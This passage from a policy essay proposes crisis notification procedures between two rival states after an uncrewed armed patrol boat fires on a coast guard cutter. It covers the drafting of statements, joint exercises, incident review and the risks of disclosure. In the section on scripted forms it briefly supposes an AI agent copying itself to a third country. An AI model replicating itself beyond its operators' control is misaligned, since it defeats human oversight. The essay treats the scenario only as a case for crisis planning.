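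This message is embarrassing because it focuses on the navy's own rules. Blaming a malfunction would be more comfortable, but B's experts are about to inspect the boat and could disprove that. A deliberately promises to keep the boats in port for only 30 days. If the inquiry dragged on and somebody else threatened the reef, A might have to break a promise to keep them there until the inquiry ended.

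### The public statement

A should publish a statement soon after the second private message, at about 08:00, so that B's leaders do not learn the news from a journalist:

> At 06:40 today one of our uncrewed patrol boats fired on a coast guard cutter from B. B reports that two sailors were wounded, and we are sorry. The patrol boat is armed and we cannot contact it, so all ships should stay at least five miles away. So far we have found no order to fire, and we are still checking. We have told B's government what we know and will make another statement at 12:00.

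Every fact in the public statement also appears in the private exchange, so nobody in B can accuse A of telling two stories. A leaves out the recall of the other boats because B can see it anyway, and announcing it would make A's leaders look to their own voters as if they were retreating. But A must admit publicly that it cannot contact the boat, because fishing crews nearby need the warning as much as the coast guard does.

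A's second private message should also say where the statement will appear, which would help B recognise a forged one. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, points out that someone can make a convincing video in minutes, while a forensic check takes days or weeks. A leader can hardly tell an angry public to wait that long. Dong therefore wants the two governments to agree to take a few hours to consult each other before either responds politically to AI-generated content during a major incident. If a video of A's admiral boasting about the shooting appeared at 09:00, B's leaders could say that they had asked A about it and expected an answer by noon.

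### Practice and review

Staff who have never filled in the form will be slow to do so in a real incident. In a monthly test, one side's duty officer could enter an invented incident in the form and send it. The other side would translate it and read back the position and the request. Both would note how long this took and which fields caused confusion. Some tests should take place at night, and every test should begin and end with the word "exercise". The two sides should keep to the schedule during a crisis, because a cancelled test would worry people.

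The intrusion at Hugging Face would make a good subject for a first joint exercise. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on it and then take Chinese questions. Each side could write the notice it would have wanted to receive in July, then compare drafts with the other. This would reveal few secrets, since OpenAI and outside investigators have already published long reports on the intrusion.

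Even this may be too ambitious at first. Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China. Of twelve subjects for an AI dialogue, they gave only nuclear risk and using AI models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of meaningful progress. Six people from unofficial talks on AI safety were more hopeful about nearly everything. Both groups are small and came partly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the officials had seen earlier agreements fail. Each government can at least rehearse its own half of the exchange alone.

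Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit forms about their relevant activities, but Puscas notes that few do so consistently. Some forms contain mistakes because officials were short of time or their agencies did not coordinate, and critics say scientific advances have made the questions outdated. Revising a notification form every year and keeping it short would help prevent similar problems.

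A review should also follow each real incident, as Godek and Elmgren propose. The simplest method is to compare the first message with the investigators' findings and mark every field that was wrong. Officers from both sides could then ask whether the sender claimed too much or the receiver read too much into the message. Under the one-page paper's proposal, a group of developers from both countries would review the reports. Developers understand the systems, but they would be studying their competitors' failures, so officials should probably decide which records they see.

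### Would the messages give too much away?

Military officers may object, and would be partly right, that a notification tells a rival where their systems are weak. Twenty notices in a year would show B that A's boats often lose contact, and B might use that knowledge. But for a system that B can see, such as the boat, a notice reveals little, because B's crews would soon notice that the boat was not responding to anyone. The form also leaves out sensors, software versions and code.

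The objection is much stronger for systems that B cannot see. If A's software for tracking B's missiles failed, a notice would reveal when A could not track them. Under the suggested trigger, A would not have to send a message, because B could not mistake a hidden fault for an attack. If the fault led A to raise its alert level, B would notice that. A could then write "We raised our alert at 03:10 and lowered it at 03:40. We are not preparing an attack" without mentioning the software.

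### Would a script fit the incident?

Real incidents will not always fit the form's boxes. A might control only nine of the ten boats in a swarm, or an agent might have copied itself to a third country. The form needs room for free text, and the rules should let an officer send it incomplete. "Unknown" must be an acceptable entry almost everywhere. In tests, both sides would get used to seeing it in first messages, so that B does not mistake it for evasion.

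One advantage of a script over free composition is that it makes omissions easier to see. If A leaves the "human order" field empty, B can notice and ask about it, whereas a well-written paragraph can hide the same gap. A hostile government could still fill in every field convincingly, so B should use the warning and the request immediately but judge A's intentions by the steps it can check.

### Would any message arrive in time?

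No message can stop an exchange of fire between two machines. But people mostly determine what happens next, by deciding whether to send a second cutter, strike the boat's home base or call an ally. These decisions usually take minutes or hours, and Pakistani bases reportedly stayed on alert for days after the Indian missile crashed.

Software can save some of those minutes. The operations centre's computers could enter the time, position and type of boat as soon as the gun fired, so the officer would only have to check the entries and send the message. Letting the computers send it without that check would be a mistake. If A had 50 boats and the software wrongly reported one shot per boat each month, B would receive 600 false alarms a year, and its duty officers would have good reason to ignore a real one.
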